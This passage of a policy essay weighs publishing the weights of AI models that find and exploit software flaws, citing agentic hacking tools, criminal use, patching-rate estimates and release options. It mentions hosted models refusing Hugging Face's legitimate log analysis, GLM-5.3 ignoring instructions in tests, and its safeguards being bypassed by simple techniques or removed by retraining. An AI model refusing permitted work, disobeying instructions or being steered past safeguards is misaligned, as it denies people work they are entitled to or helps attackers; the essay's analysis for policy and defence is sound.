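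The contest required finalists to publish their systems, and four did so when DARPA announced the results. The systems mostly combined commercial language models with older tools such as fuzzers. Publishing them therefore released the software around a model, called a *harness*, while the companies behind the models could still refuse requests or close accounts. The systems also read source code and write patches, which is less useful to a criminal than attacking live machines.

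HexStrike AI, a free program that lets a language model operate more than 150 security tools, does attack live machines. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing its use against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use for remote access. The posts are documented, but the claim that HexStrike made the attacks work comes only from the posters. Check Point also warned that such tools could cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to minutes, but it inferred this from the design.

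Villager, from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, also connects AI models to hacking tools. The security firm Straiker counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals could adopt Villager, as they did Cobalt Strike. Downloads can come from researchers and automated copying as well as criminals, and Straiker did not identify a victim.

There is better evidence that criminals use AI agents in general. Aspen Digital describes a ransomware attack, reported by the security firm Sysdig in July 2026, in which an agent rewrote its failing exploit in 31 seconds. Aspen Digital does not name the model, so it is unclear whether open release made the attack possible. As with Metasploit, the benefit of open release to criminals is plausible but hard to measure.

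### The case for publishing weights

Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few closed companies. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If Z.ai's count is right, this is good evidence that the model helps find flaws. But Z.ai did the searching, not the small teams it wants to equip, and small projects already lack people to make the fixes.

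Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. To get these savings, a hospital or a volunteer maintainer would usually need a hosting company to run the model, since even at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs 320 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 needs 2,800. Publication still helps these users because any host can offer the model and no developer can exclude a country.

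Published weights also let organisations that can afford the hardware study secret code or a break-in without sending the data to anyone. Hugging Face did this in July, when hosted models refused to analyse its logs. Customer-held records and zero data retention solve part of the privacy problem for closed models, but they would not have prevented those refusals.

The 18-day shutdown of Fable is the best evidence that defenders benefit from open models, because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. But six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese, according to Aspen Digital, so users who want the next version would depend on a few Chinese companies and their government. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts think Beijing may soon change its policy.

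Most tests of hacking ability require only permission to run the model, which weakens the case for publishing the weights to allow outside scrutiny. AISI and CAISI, for example, published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings, including some at AISI, do need the weights.

### The case against

A developer cannot recall published weights, monitor their use or repair their safeguards. Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 in several ways, including screening for risky requests and training the model to refuse malicious ones. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and retrain it to stop refusing.

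Attackers may not need to do that. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed on protected Claude models. They work for a competitor, but other tests support their finding. Ament and colleagues met no refusals while building their Firefox attacks, even from Z.ai's own hosted service, though they had described the work as a security exercise. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These results also show that hosting a model adds little protection if the host doesn't use its controls.

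Honest users face a risk too. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some tests. An organisation that runs such a model on its own machines has to contain it without the developer's help.

It is much less clear how much harm open release has caused so far. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. By then GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month, with little public sign of damage. A run of critical flaws in popular software, which people called "Black October", came next, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

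In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it. Lambert now expects an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry maintains software. Lambert also points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to open the page.

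This evidence gives neither side much support. Many of the October flaws may have been found because defenders were searching harder. But an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with a developer, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Two months is also a short time to judge a release that nobody can reverse.

The danger of publishing a model depends on what is already available. If Anthropic published a model no better than GLM-5.3, attackers would gain little and defenders would have another supplier. Publishing Mythos 5.2 would give every attacker abilities that no open-weight model is known to have. Publication does have benefits for price, privacy and independence, but existing open models already provide part of each. The case against publishing the strongest exploit-finding models is therefore better than the case for it.

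### Options between closed and open

A developer can publish the harness and withhold the weights, as the AI Cyber Challenge teams in effect did. This shares a lot of practical skill. Aspen Digital describes how Niels Provos used a harness with commercially available models to reproduce some of Mythos's findings. The model's provider can still block misuse, but only if the user chooses a model with working safeguards. A published harness becomes riskier as open-weight models improve, because attackers can pair the two.

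Another option is to publish a model that is weaker at hacking. Moonshot cut hacking data before the planned release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

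Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmarks, that the reduced model might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like theirs. Mythos Preview got its hacking ability from general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing hacking data probably cannot remove all of a model's hacking ability. Someone with the weights could also restore some of what was removed by training the model on public exploits. This takes more data and expertise than removing refusals, and training a model of about three trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot's approach should therefore hinder ordinary criminals more than states.

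A developer could also give the weights to a few secured institutions. This suits research on how a model works, but every copy adds to the risk of a leak. In July, Cisco took a less risky approach with Antares, a family of small open-weight models that search code for flaws, which it released for verified defenders. The models' size probably limits what a thief would gain.

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights so that defenders can patch first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

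Two weeks is long enough to find many flaws but not to fix them. Even for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, the median time to a complete fix has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital. Each published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, as the Firefox attacks showed. A patching period therefore has to last until most users have installed the updates, and it cannot protect code written after it ends.

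### Does a longer lead help more than faster fixing?

Suppose defenders know about a set of flaws when the head start begins, and fix a share *r* of the remaining ones each month. If the head start lasts *L* months, they will have fixed a share 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ of the set by the end of it.

Anthropic's open-source reports give a rough idea of *r*. On 22 May 2026, 1,499 of the reported flaws had no known patch. By 2 November, maintainers had patched at most 532 of these, or about 8% of the remaining ones each month. They seem to start with the serious flaws, since by 22 May they had patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws (14%), compared with 6% of all reported flaws.

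The table shows the share fixed before an equal open model appears.

| Fixed each month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 16% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 32% | 69% | 90% | 99% |

With a six-month lead and the 8% rate, only 39% of the flaws would be fixed. Doubling the lead would raise that share to 63%, and doubling the rate would raise it to 65%. The two changes have almost the same effect because the result depends mainly on the rate multiplied by the time.

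Delays in reporting change this slightly. If the developer spends the first two months checking findings before telling any maintainer, only four months of a six-month lead remain for repairs, and the share fixed falls to 28%. Doubling the lead then raises the share to 57%, while doubling the repair rate raises it only to 50%. But reporting two months earlier has the same effect as extending the lead by two months, and the developer can do it without anyone else's cooperation.

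Fixing flaws faster is a better use of effort than trying to extend the lead. A developer has little control over the lead, which ends when any capable competitor decides to publish or somebody steals the weights. Chinese restrictions on open release could lengthen it, and so could stopping competitors from copying a model through its answers, but neither is certain. Checking reports before sending them, paying maintainers and shipping updates sooner all speed up fixing. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Faster fixing also keeps helping after the lead has ended, and it protects against attackers using older models.

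Restriction can also slow repairs if it keeps out organisations that would fix their own code. Suppose a tightly restricted model has a lead of seven months and defenders fix 8% of the remaining flaws each month. They would fix 44% of the flaws before the lead ended. If wider access cut the lead to five months, perhaps because somebody copied the model sooner, defenders would have to fix about 11% a month to reach the same total. If they fixed 15% a month, they would reach 56%. The developer would still have to weigh that gain against any attacks by the new users.
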